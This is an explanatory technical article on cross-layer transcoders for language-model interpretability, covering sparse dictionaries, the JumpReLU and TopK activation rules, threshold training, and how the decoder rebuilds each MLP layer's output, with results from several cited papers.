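# Cross-layer transcoders: sparse features that read one layer of a language model and write to later ones

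## Background: transformer layers and sparse dictionaries

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a tool for studying how a large language model arrives at its output. It is a separate network that researchers train to imitate all of the model's MLP blocks together. These blocks do much of the processing inside each layer. The CLT's units are called features. A CLT may have millions of them, but only a hundred or so are active on any one word, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a city or the last digit of a sum. Each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's MLP block and of every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used such features in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to chart the steps between a prompt and the model's next word.

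Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are a tool from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. A CLT reads a vector inside the model and predicts the result of a computation that the model performs on it. People often describe CLTs as a kind of sparse autoencoder, an older and similar tool from the same field, but a sparse autoencoder reproduces the vector it reads.

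### One layer of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Each block reads the vector, computes a result, and adds it to the vector. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream.

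Write $h^{\ell-1}$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$. The layer's update is then

$$x^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}), \qquad y^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}), \qquad h^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + y^{\ell}.$$

Attention comes first and is the only place where token positions exchange information. Each attention block contains several heads. A head computes a pattern of weights that sets how much each position draws on itself and on earlier positions, then adds the weighted mix of information from those positions. For a given pattern, the head's output is linear in its input.

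The MLP block reads the sum $x^{\ell}$ at one position at a time and knows nothing of the others. In its standard form it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to a much longer one, $\sigma$ applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length. A common choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$ are the block's neurons.

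Because every block only adds, the input to any MLP block is a plain sum of everything that came before it:

$$x^{\ell} = h^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \mathrm{Attn}^{k}(h^{k-1}) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell-1} y^{k}.$$

So the MLP in layer 12 can read whatever the MLP in layer 3 wrote without any layer in between passing it on. The equations leave out normalization, which rescales the vector before a block reads it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do the same in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, arguing that for a fixed input the rescaling mostly amounts to a single common factor.

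### Why neurons are hard to read, and what a dictionary does about it

The obvious way to study an MLP block is to note which words activate each neuron, but this works only occasionally. A neuron can be labelled "blue" if it is strongly active on the word "blue" and barely active elsewhere, and if it shifts the output towards blue things when a researcher increases its activation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no obvious connection.

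The usual explanation is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles, and a network can use these to represent more than $d$ concepts. For example, a plane can represent three concepts as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. The reading for each concept is the dot product of the current vector with its arrow. If only concept 1 is present, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving only concept 1. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which are weaker but still identify the right pair. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. Three concepts can therefore share two dimensions if they seldom occur together. Neither coordinate of the plane represents a single concept, and individual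 neurons have the same problem.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every concept. Barez and colleagues cite this result and add that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even when there is no superposition, so the success of those methods is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem.

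A sparse dictionary gives up on neurons and searches for the arrows. It holds a large stock of directions, far more than the vector has dimensions, and tries to write each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The simplest version in use is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It reads a vector $x$, say from the residual stream, and computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1 .$$

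Each entry $a_i$ is the activation of one feature. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is that feature's encoder vector, which determines how active it is. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, which it adds to the output when it is active. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

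A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has the same parts. It reads the input $x$ of one MLP block and predicts the output $y$ of that block:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1 .$$

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe the training objective as the only difference between an SAE and a transcoder, but it is a large difference. Without the sparsity penalty, an SAE could reconstruct $x$ perfectly by copying it, which would reveal nothing. Copying does not help a transcoder, because it has to learn what the MLP does to $x$, using a wide layer of mostly inactive features in place of a narrower layer of neurons that are usually active.

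### Getting past the nonlinearity

The difference matters as soon as the goal is to trace a computation. Researchers call the result of such tracing a circuit: a set of features, with arrows for the influence of one on another. Suppose that one SAE reads the residual stream before an MLP block and another reads it afterwards, and that the question is how a feature $z$ in the earlier SAE affects a feature $z'$ in the later one. The standard estimate multiplies the activation of $z$ by a gradient,

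$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z},$$

where $y$ is the MLP's activation. The last factor runs through all the neurons of the block, and it changes with the input. A single neuron is enough to show why. Let it compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(u + v - 1)$, where $u$ and $v$ are the contributions of two features. With $v = 0$, raising $u$ from 0 to 1 has no effect. With $v = 1$ the same change raises the neuron's output by 1. An SAE feature is typically a mixture of very many such neurons.

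An influence measured on one prompt may therefore be absent on the next. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an early feature for Polish surnames that matters for a later feature on some input. Measurements on that input alone can't show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active when the later one is not. Averaging over many inputs loses the information about any particular one.

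With transcoders in place of the MLP blocks the difficulty goes away. Take feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ and feature $j$ in a later layer $\ell'$, at the same token. Feature $i$ adds its decoder vector $d_i$, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The vector stays there until the encoder vector $e_j$ of feature $j$ takes a dot product with the stream. The direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ is

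$$a_i^{\ell}\,\bigl(d_i^{\ell} \cdot e_j^{\ell'}\bigr).$$

Only the activation depends on the prompt, because the dot product is computed from the transcoders' weights alone. Influence that passes through the MLP blocks in between appears separately, as paths through other features.

The same method works on the input side. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary shows which tokens directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The feature looks like a detector of Polish and similar surnames, and Dunefsky and colleagues could infer this from the weights without running the model on any text.

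Ameisen and colleagues distinguish transcoders from SAEs by saying that a transcoder decomposes computations, whereas an SAE decomposes representations. However, the product above is exact only for the transcoder. It is approximate for the MLP that the transcoder imitates, and how good the approximation is has to be checked in each case.

Transcoder features do not seem harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open research model, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, and were unsure about 8 in each group. A difference of three features in one layer of one model does not show that transcoder features are easier to interpret, but it is evidence that they are not much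 harder.

### The same concept, layer after layer

Even when they bridge the nonlinearity, dictionaries trained separately on each layer learn the same concept repeatedly, and this duplication led to CLTs.

SAEs trained on the residual stream almost unavoidably learn the same concept again in several layers, because whatever a block writes there tends to stay. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give a made-up example in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Concepts 1 and 2 are present from layer $L$ onwards. The MLPs in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into concept 3, and all three are still there in layer $L+4$. SAEs trained layer by layer would find concepts 1 and 2 five times each and concept 3 three times, which makes 13 features where three would be enough. Most of the causal arrows between these features would only link a concept to itself in the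 next layer.

Per-layer transcoders only partly avoid this problem. They model only what each MLP newly writes, so they don't need features for a concept that merely sits in the residual stream, but several MLPs may write the same concept. When Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Successive MLP blocks were evidently writing Copenhagen into the stream repeatedly. Such chains clutter the analysis and break easily. If the transcoder at one layer lacks its Copenhagen feature, a researcher cannot trace the path back to the prompt.

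Why would a model write the same thing repeatedly? Lindsey and colleagues suggest cross-layer superposition. If many neurons within a layer can share the work of representing a concept, then neurons in neighbouring layers might share it too. Layer $\ell+1$ reads nearly the same residual stream as layer $\ell$, plus whatever layer $\ell$'s MLP and the next attention block have added. Suppose that for some concept these additions make no difference. Both MLPs then work from the same $x^{\ell}$, and their joint output is

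$$y^{\ell} + y^{\ell+1} \approx \begin{bmatrix} W_2^{\ell} & W_2^{\ell+1} \end{bmatrix} \sigma\!\left( \begin{bmatrix} W_1^{\ell} \\ W_1^{\ell+1} \end{bmatrix} x^{\ell} + \begin{bmatrix} b_1^{\ell} \\ b_1^{\ell+1} \end{bmatrix} \right) + b_2^{\ell} + b_2^{\ell+1},$$

which is the formula of a single MLP with the neurons of both. The layers come one after the other, but for this concept they act as parallel branches. Lindsey and colleagues think this quite natural in a model that has more layers than the computation has steps. A dictionary confined to either layer would see half of the job, and the sensible remedy would be one feature that covers both.

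The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found many features that build up and fade gradually over several layers, as the hypothesis predicts. But they note that the same pattern would appear if a single layer produced the feature outright and the next one amplified it.

In many models, the residual stream vector grows exponentially in length from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner observed this in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, and Ameisen and colleagues see the same growth in their research model. Normalization divides by that length, so an old contribution shrinks relative to newer ones unless later layers amplify it by writing it again.

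Another possibility is that part of what an MLP does is linear and carries existing features forward. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from several laboratories, raise this idea on the interpretability site Neuronpedia. They note that transcoders with an added linear connection from input to output should capture this effect, but these work less well than CLTs as a basis for circuits. They list what cross-layer connections correspond to in the model as an open question.

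How far to trust a merged feature depends on whether the two layers it covers act as one. If they do, a single feature describes them better than two would. But if one layer computes a result and the next amplifies it, a single feature leaves out a step in the model's computation.

### From autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding to natural images in 1996. In 2021, Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to the residual stream at all layers of a transformer, treating the same direction as the same feature at every layer. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models followed in 2023. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares a model's features at different points in its training, cites Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Huben and colleagues (2024) for SAEs.

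Templeton and colleagues and Li and colleagues had proposed transcoders but not pursued them. In June 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues took up the idea on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a dictionary that reads and reconstructs several layers at once. A feature counts as the same across layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes between layers. Their note, which they asked readers to treat as preliminary work, also mentions first experiments with "cross-layer transcoders", whose features read one layer and predict the MLP outputs from that layer onward.

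*Circuit Tracing* turned those experiments into a full method in March 2025, with CLTs for the 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the time one of Anthropic's commercial models. Two other research organisations, EleutherAI and Goodfire, have since built their own versions. But in 2026 Barez and colleagues listed only a few applications, including a study of how GPT-2 compares numbers and one of multilingual representations. They attributed this to the difficulty of training CLTs at scale and of using the resulting circuits.

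## The encoder: how a feature reads one layer

A cross-layer transcoder has a separate encoder for every layer of the model. The encoder at layer $\ell$ turns one vector from the residual stream into the activations of all the features that belong to that layer. Ameisen and colleagues write it as

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right).$$

The input $x^{\ell}$ is the vector that the layer's MLP reads, after attention has added its output. A feature in layer 12 can therefore respond to information that the layer's attention block has brought over from an earlier token, but not to anything that the layer's MLP computes from it. Like the MLP, the encoder works on one token position at a time.

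The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ has one row per feature and one column per entry of the residual stream. In *CLT-Forge*, a paper describing an open software library, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. The CLT has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, and the model's residual stream has 2,048 entries. Each encoder matrix therefore holds about 134 million numbers, and each layer has 32 times as many features as the residual stream has entries.

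The pre-activation of feature $i$ is the dot product of its encoder vector $e_i^{\ell}$, which is row $i$ of the encoder matrix, with the input: $z_i^{\ell} = e_i^{\ell} \cdot x^{\ell}$. For example, if the stream had only three entries and $x^{\ell} = (2, -1, 0.5)$, a feature with the encoder vector $(1, 0, 2)$ would have a pre-activation of $2 + 0 + 1 = 3$, and one with the encoder vector $(0, 1, 1)$ would have $0 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$.

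The encoder of a per-layer transcoder works the same way, with each feature reading only one layer. If attention brings in information about a relevant word only at layer 9, no layer 5 feature can respond to it, so the dictionary needs another feature at a later layer.

### From pre-activation to activation

Almost every feature has some nonzero pre-activation on every token, so the encoder needs a rule that discards nearly all of them. JumpReLU applies a threshold:

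$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each feature has its own positive threshold $\theta$, learned along with the weights. ReLU is the same function with the threshold at zero. A third rule, TopK, keeps the $K$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, without using a threshold.

The table applies these rules to the pre-activations of four features on three tokens. For simplicity, all four features have the threshold $\theta = 1$, and $K$ is 2. The third column shows ReLU with a bias of −1, so the encoder first subtracts 1 from every pre-activation.

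| Pre-activations | ReLU | ReLU, bias −1 | JumpReLU, θ = 1 | TopK, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A: 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.8 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 2.0, 0.2, 0, 0 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 |
| Token B: 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.2 | 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0 | 1.5, 1.3, 0, 0 |
| Token C: 0.7, 0.6, −0.1, −0.9 | 0.7, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.6, 0, 0 |

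The number of active features varies from token to token with JumpReLU but is fixed with TopK, here at two. Both select the same features on token A. On token B, three features exceed JumpReLU's threshold, and TopK drops the third although it is nearly as strong as the second. On token C, no feature exceeds the threshold, but TopK still keeps two weak ones.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to sparse autoencoders to fix a weakness shown in the two ReLU columns. A feature's pre-activation is typically high when its concept is present, and low but not always negative when the concept is absent. Plain ReLU lets low values above zero through as false positives, such as the 0.4 on token A. A negative bias removes them but also lowers genuine activations by the same amount, so 3.0 becomes 2.0.

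The L1 penalty on the sum of the activations makes them too small as well. Take a single feature whose decoder vector has length 1, and let the target be $s$ times that vector. The loss is then

$$(s - a)^2 + \lambda a, \qquad \text{with its minimum at } a = s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}.$$

With $s = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, training settles on an activation of 2.5, an effect called shrinkage. It happens because the penalty depends on how strongly a feature is active, though it was only meant to limit how many features are active. In a transcoder, shrinkage would also weaken every link from the feature to later ones, since the feature's activation multiplies its effect on them.

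The L1 penalty can also be lowered easily without making the features sparser. Halving a feature's activations and doubling its decoder vector halves the penalty but leaves the output unchanged. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty therefore need a constraint on the length of the decoder vectors, or a penalty that takes the length into account. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid both problems with an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each active feature, however strongly it activates.

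### Training a threshold that has no gradient

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when the parameter moves slightly. On any single token, the loss is flat in the threshold $\theta$ except at one point, where it jumps, so the gradient is zero everywhere else. If a feature has a pre-activation of 1.2 and a threshold of 1, raising the threshold to 1.1 leaves the activation at 1.2, and the feature still adds 1 to the count. Raising the threshold to 1.3 switches the feature off.

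The average loss over all tokens behaves better. As the threshold rises, it passes the pre-activation of one token after another, and over enough tokens the jumps add up to a smooth slope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive this slope for an SAE with an L0 penalty:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i\,\bigr] - \lambda\Bigr)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

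The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of tokens whose pre-activation lies right at the threshold, since a small change in the threshold affects only these tokens. The first term in the large brackets is the average increase in squared error when feature $i$ drops out on such a token, and $\lambda$ is the penalty saved. If the increase is larger than $\lambda$, the slope is positive and training lowers the threshold; otherwise training raises it. The threshold stops moving when a borderline activation reduces the squared error by $\lambda$ on average.

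In practice hardly any token lies exactly at the threshold, so the slope has to come from tokens nearby. A straight-through estimator makes this possible. The forward pass, which computes the output, uses the true JumpReLU. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, uses an invented derivative in its place:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z)}{\partial \theta} := \begin{cases} -\theta/\varepsilon & \text{if } |z - \theta| < \varepsilon/2, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

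The count of active features gets a similar derivative, $-1/\varepsilon$ inside the same window, whose width $\varepsilon$ is called the bandwidth. Suppose $\theta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and 20 of the 1,000 tokens in a batch have pre-activations between 0.95 and 1.05. Only those 20 tokens contribute to the gradient for this threshold, and the estimated density is $20/(1{,}000 \times 0.1) = 0.2$. A narrower window would contain fewer tokens and give a noisier estimate. A wider one would bias the estimate by including tokens that are not borderline.

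Rajamanoharan and colleagues justify the estimator by showing that averaging these invented gradients over a batch is the same as estimating the true slope by kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method. They tried several bandwidths and found that 0.001 worked well across models and layers.

Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs with a variant that Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) describe in an informal Anthropic note in *Circuits Updates*. The variant stores the logarithm of each threshold, which keeps the threshold positive. Its bandwidth is 2, which is not directly comparable with the original method's bandwidth because the two groups scale their data differently. In the original method, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, and the encoder and decoder weights are trained only to reduce the reconstruction error. In Anthropic's variant, the sparsity penalty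 is a tanh function of the activation and trains all parameters. The variant also adds a small penalty on inactive features, which gives them a gradient. Conerly and colleagues found this penalty "extremely helpful in reducing dead features", but they had not tested most of the variant's design choices separately.

Results for "JumpReLU" can depend heavily on which training method a group used, at least for SAEs. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one practitioner's attempts with both the original method and Anthropic's. With the original, L0 barely fell for the first billion or so training tokens, and raising the penalty seemed to have no effect until then. With Anthropic's, L0 responded to the penalty and training needed far fewer tokens.

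There is only modest evidence that JumpReLU works better than the simpler rules in CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with the tanh penalty did modestly better than the alternatives, but suspected that others could do about as well. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from several laboratories, found that JumpReLU worked best on GPT-2 but saw little difference between JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK on Llama 3.2 1B. They also warn that the penalty coefficient, the constant inside the tanh and the learning rate affect one another, and a bad combination leaves many features dead.

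### One budget for all layers

TopK has no sparsity penalty to tune, because the researcher sets $K$ directly. In a CLT, the researcher must also decide whether to choose the top features within each layer or across the whole model. Per-Layer TopK, the direct extension from SAEs, gives every layer the same number of active features. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer TopK* that this wastes features, because some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others.

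Their method pools the features of all $L$ layers on each token and keeps the $K$ with the highest scores. The score of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$s_i^{\ell} = \max(z_i^{\ell}, 0)\cdot\bigl\|\,[\,w_i^{\ell\to\ell};\, w_i^{\ell\to\ell+1};\, \dots;\, w_i^{\ell\to L}\,]\,\bigr\|_2 ,$$

where $w_i^{\ell\to\ell'}$ is the feature's decoder vector for layer $\ell'$ and the brackets join all its decoder vectors into one long vector. The score thus measures the size of everything the feature would write. For example, a feature with a pre-activation of 2 and two decoder vectors of lengths 0.3 and 0.4 has a joined length of 0.5 and a score of 1.0. A feature with a pre-activation of only 0.8 but four decoder vectors of length 1 has a joined length of 2 and a score of 1.6, so it ranks higher. The score only decides which features to keep. A chosen feature's activation is still its own pre-activation,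 with negative values set to zero.

Under the pooled rule, a feature's pre-activation still comes from a single layer, but whether the feature is active depends on the scores of features in every layer, including later ones. A feature in layer 3 can be inactive because many features in layer 20 score highly on the same token. This works when the original model has already run and the inputs to all its MLPs are available. It would be a problem if the features had to replace the MLPs one layer at a time, because selecting features in layer 3 would require scores from layer 20, which depend on what layer 3 writes.

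Zhuo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers. They trained each CLT on 3.2 billion tokens, with 32,768 features per layer and a budget of 360 active features per token across all layers, an average of 10 per layer. To help the TopK versions start, they allowed 3,600 active features and cut the number to 360 over the first quarter of training. An extra loss trained dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

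The comparison included JumpReLU and Cross-Layer BatchTopK, a variant that pools the budget over the tokens of a training batch as well as over layers. The next table gives the results. L0 is the number of active features over all layers. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the MLP outputs, averaged over layers, so lower is better. A feature counts as dead if it was never active in the last 250 training steps, about 8.2 million tokens. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the model's output that runs from the prompt through features alone, and higher is better.

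| Method | L0 | FVU | Dead features | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, after training | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, during training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% | – |

Per-Layer and Cross-Layer TopK give the cleanest comparison because they had the same budget and training settings. Pooling lowered the FVU by only 0.57 percentage points, but that average combines larger gains and losses. Per-Layer TopK, with 10 features in every layer, had an FVU of about 5 to 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK used an average of 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10 to 22, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16, and fewer than one in layer 36. From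 layer 5 to layer 27, the number of features it assigned to a layer correlated at 0.85 with that layer's FVU under the fixed budget.

In layers 15 to 19, the FVU fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points. In all, 27 layers improved, and the last nine, which had lost most of their features, got worse by up to 2.2 points. Difficulty does not fully explain the allocation, since layer 3 received 13.8 features although it is easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues connect this with the ability of early features to write to every later layer with little overhead.

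The replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617, a larger relative change than in the FVU. The score is an average over 100 prompts, and Zhuo and colleagues give no measure of spread. They chose prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly and where that token was uncommon, absent from the prompt and not too easy to predict. JumpReLU came second at 0.589 despite its poor FVU. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths to follow. A completeness score, which gives partial credit to a graph with some gaps, differed little between the methods: 0.902 for Cross-Layer TopK, 0.897 for JumpReLU and 0.894 for Per-Layer TopK.

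JumpReLU's poor reconstruction is harder to interpret, because Zhuo and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, tested only one JumpReLU recipe on one model. They used neither the original L0 penalty nor Anthropic's tanh penalty. Their penalty came from Gemma Scope 2, a Google DeepMind project:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{360}\,\bigl(\|a\|_0 - 360\bigr)^2 .$$

The slope of this penalty falls to zero as L0 approaches the target of 360, but activating another feature still reduces the reconstruction error a little. L0 therefore settles above the target, where the two effects balance, which was at 452 in this run. A larger $\lambda$ would bring L0 closer to 360, but Zhuo and colleagues found that many features die if L0 falls too fast.

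The dead features probably account for much of the gap. Zhuo and colleagues found that the FVU of Cross-Layer TopK falls in proportion to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer. By this formula, removing 41.2% of its features would raise its FVU to about 29.5%, nearly halfway to JumpReLU's 32.17%. This estimate is rough, and it ignores JumpReLU's larger budget, which should have lowered JumpReLU's FVU.

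Better training settings might have kept more of those features alive. All four methods shared one learning-rate schedule, although Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU is sensitive to the learning rate, among other settings. Draye and colleagues, who use JumpReLU and follow Anthropic's training advice, report that their CLTs explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, an FVU of 20 to 30%. Those models are much smaller than Qwen3-8B-Base, so the figures don't show that JumpReLU would have matched TopK there, but they are a reason to doubt that 32.17% is the best JumpReLU can do. The stronger finding is that TopK reached its target without a search for the right penalty, which matters when every trial run takes a lot of compute.

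BatchTopK had the lowest FVU during training, but not afterward. It selects features by comparing all tokens in a batch, but a researcher who later applies the CLT to a single prompt has no such batch. Researchers therefore usually give each feature a fixed threshold after training, equal to its smallest selected activation in a batch, averaged over many batches. This average excludes batches in which the feature was never active. Since features tend to be active in bursts, the average comes from the batches where the feature was strongest, so the threshold is too high, especially for rare features. With these thresholds, the CLT had 289 active features per token, down from 360 in training, and its FVU rose from 26.98% to 29.04%.

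Better calibration of the thresholds may close this gap. *decode clt*, an open library for training CLTs, also converts BatchTopK to fixed thresholds but then adjusts them layer by layer. According to its documentation, this often raises performance above its level at the end of training. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tried BatchTopK and a TopK pooled over all layers before Zhuo and colleagues did, and early results for both were competitive with ordinary TopK.

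A fixed number of active features also speeds up training. Most of the computation in training a CLT happens in the decoders, because each feature writes to many layers. If exactly 360 features are active on each token, the program can fetch their decoder vectors and skip all the others. On 128 GPUs, dividing the decoder among the GPUs differently cut a training step from 1.025 to 0.552 seconds, and skipping the inactive features cut it to 0.355 seconds, a 2.9-fold speedup overall.

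Zhuo and colleagues measured this speedup against a dense TopK-style implementation and did not time JumpReLU, which can use the same shortcut. Draye and colleagues' library monitors L0 and starts skipping inactive features once few enough features are active. Their Llama-3.2-1B run had reached that point by a third of the way through training. With JumpReLU, however, a feature just below its threshold is inactive but still receives a gradient from the straight-through estimator, so skipping it discards part of the training signal. Ameisen and colleagues thought this might not matter, but they had not tried skipping such features.

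## The decoders: how each layer's MLP output is rebuilt

For each token, the encoders produce an activation for every feature in every layer, and most of these activations are zero. The decoders turn them into a prediction of each MLP block's output. A per-layer transcoder uses only the features of the block's own layer. A CLT adds contributions from the features of earlier layers. Feature $i$ in layer $\ell'$ has a separate decoder vector $w_i^{\ell'\to\ell}$ for each layer $\ell$ from its own to the last. Its contribution to layer $\ell$ is this vector times its activation. Together, the features of layer $\ell'$ contribute

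$$\sum_i a_i^{\ell'}\,w_i^{\ell'\to\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

where the columns of the matrix are the decoder vectors. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is the sum of these contributions over all layers up to and including $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Ameisen and colleagues use this form, as do Zhuo and colleagues. Draye and colleagues add a bias vector for each target layer, which is the same for every token. Without biases, the prediction is zero in every layer when no feature is active.

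For the first three layers, the formula gives

$$\begin{aligned} \hat{y}^{1} &= W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to1}a^{1}, \\ \hat{y}^{2} &= W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to2}a^{1} + W_{\text{dec}}^{2\to2}a^{2}, \\ \hat{y}^{3} &= W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to3}a^{1} + W_{\text{dec}}^{2\to3}a^{2} + W_{\text{dec}}^{3\to3}a^{3}, \end{aligned}$$

or, as a single equation,

$$\begin{bmatrix} \hat{y}^{1} \\ \hat{y}^{2} \\ \hat{y}^{3} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to1} & 0 & 0 \\ W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to2} & W_{\text{dec}}^{2\to2} & 0 \\ W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to3} & W_{\text{dec}}^{2\to3} & W_{\text{dec}}^{3\to3} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} a^{1} \\ a^{2} \\ a^{3} \end{bmatrix}.$$

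Each column of blocks contains everything one layer's features write, and each row contains everything used to predict one MLP's output. The blocks on the diagonal connect features to the output of their own layer's MLP. The zeros above the diagonal mean that no feature writes to an earlier layer. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) call this a triangular decoder architecture in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, which applies CLTs to models that process image patches much as language models process tokens.

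The prediction for each layer can draw on features from that layer and all earlier ones, so deeper layers have more features available. If each of 36 layers has ten active features, the prediction for layer 1 uses 10 features, while the prediction for layer 36 can use all 360. This helps explain why Cross-Layer TopK leaves the last layers of Qwen3-8B-Base with so few features of their own. Zhuo and colleagues point out that features from earlier layers already supply part of those layers' outputs.

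### One activation, many decoder vectors

Each feature has a separate decoder vector for each target layer, so it can write in a different direction at each one. A single shared vector would need far fewer parameters but would probably fit badly. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and found that most features' directions drifted substantially from layer to layer, though much less than chance would predict.

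A feature has a single activation per token, so its contributions to different layers keep the same proportions on every token. These contributions also can't respond to anything that happens after the layer where the feature reads. Suppose a feature in layer 5 writes to layer 9, and on some token the attention block in layer 7 brings in information that changes the output of the MLP in layer 9. The layer 5 feature still makes its full contribution, and features in layers 7 to 9 have to correct it.

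Each decoder vector predicts what one MLP adds to the residual stream, not the stream's total contents at that layer. Suppose the MLP in layer 1 writes a vector $v$ whenever some concept is present, and later MLPs write nothing related to it. The residual stream carries $v$ forward, so a CLT feature for the concept needs the decoder vector $v$ for layer 1 and zero for every other layer.

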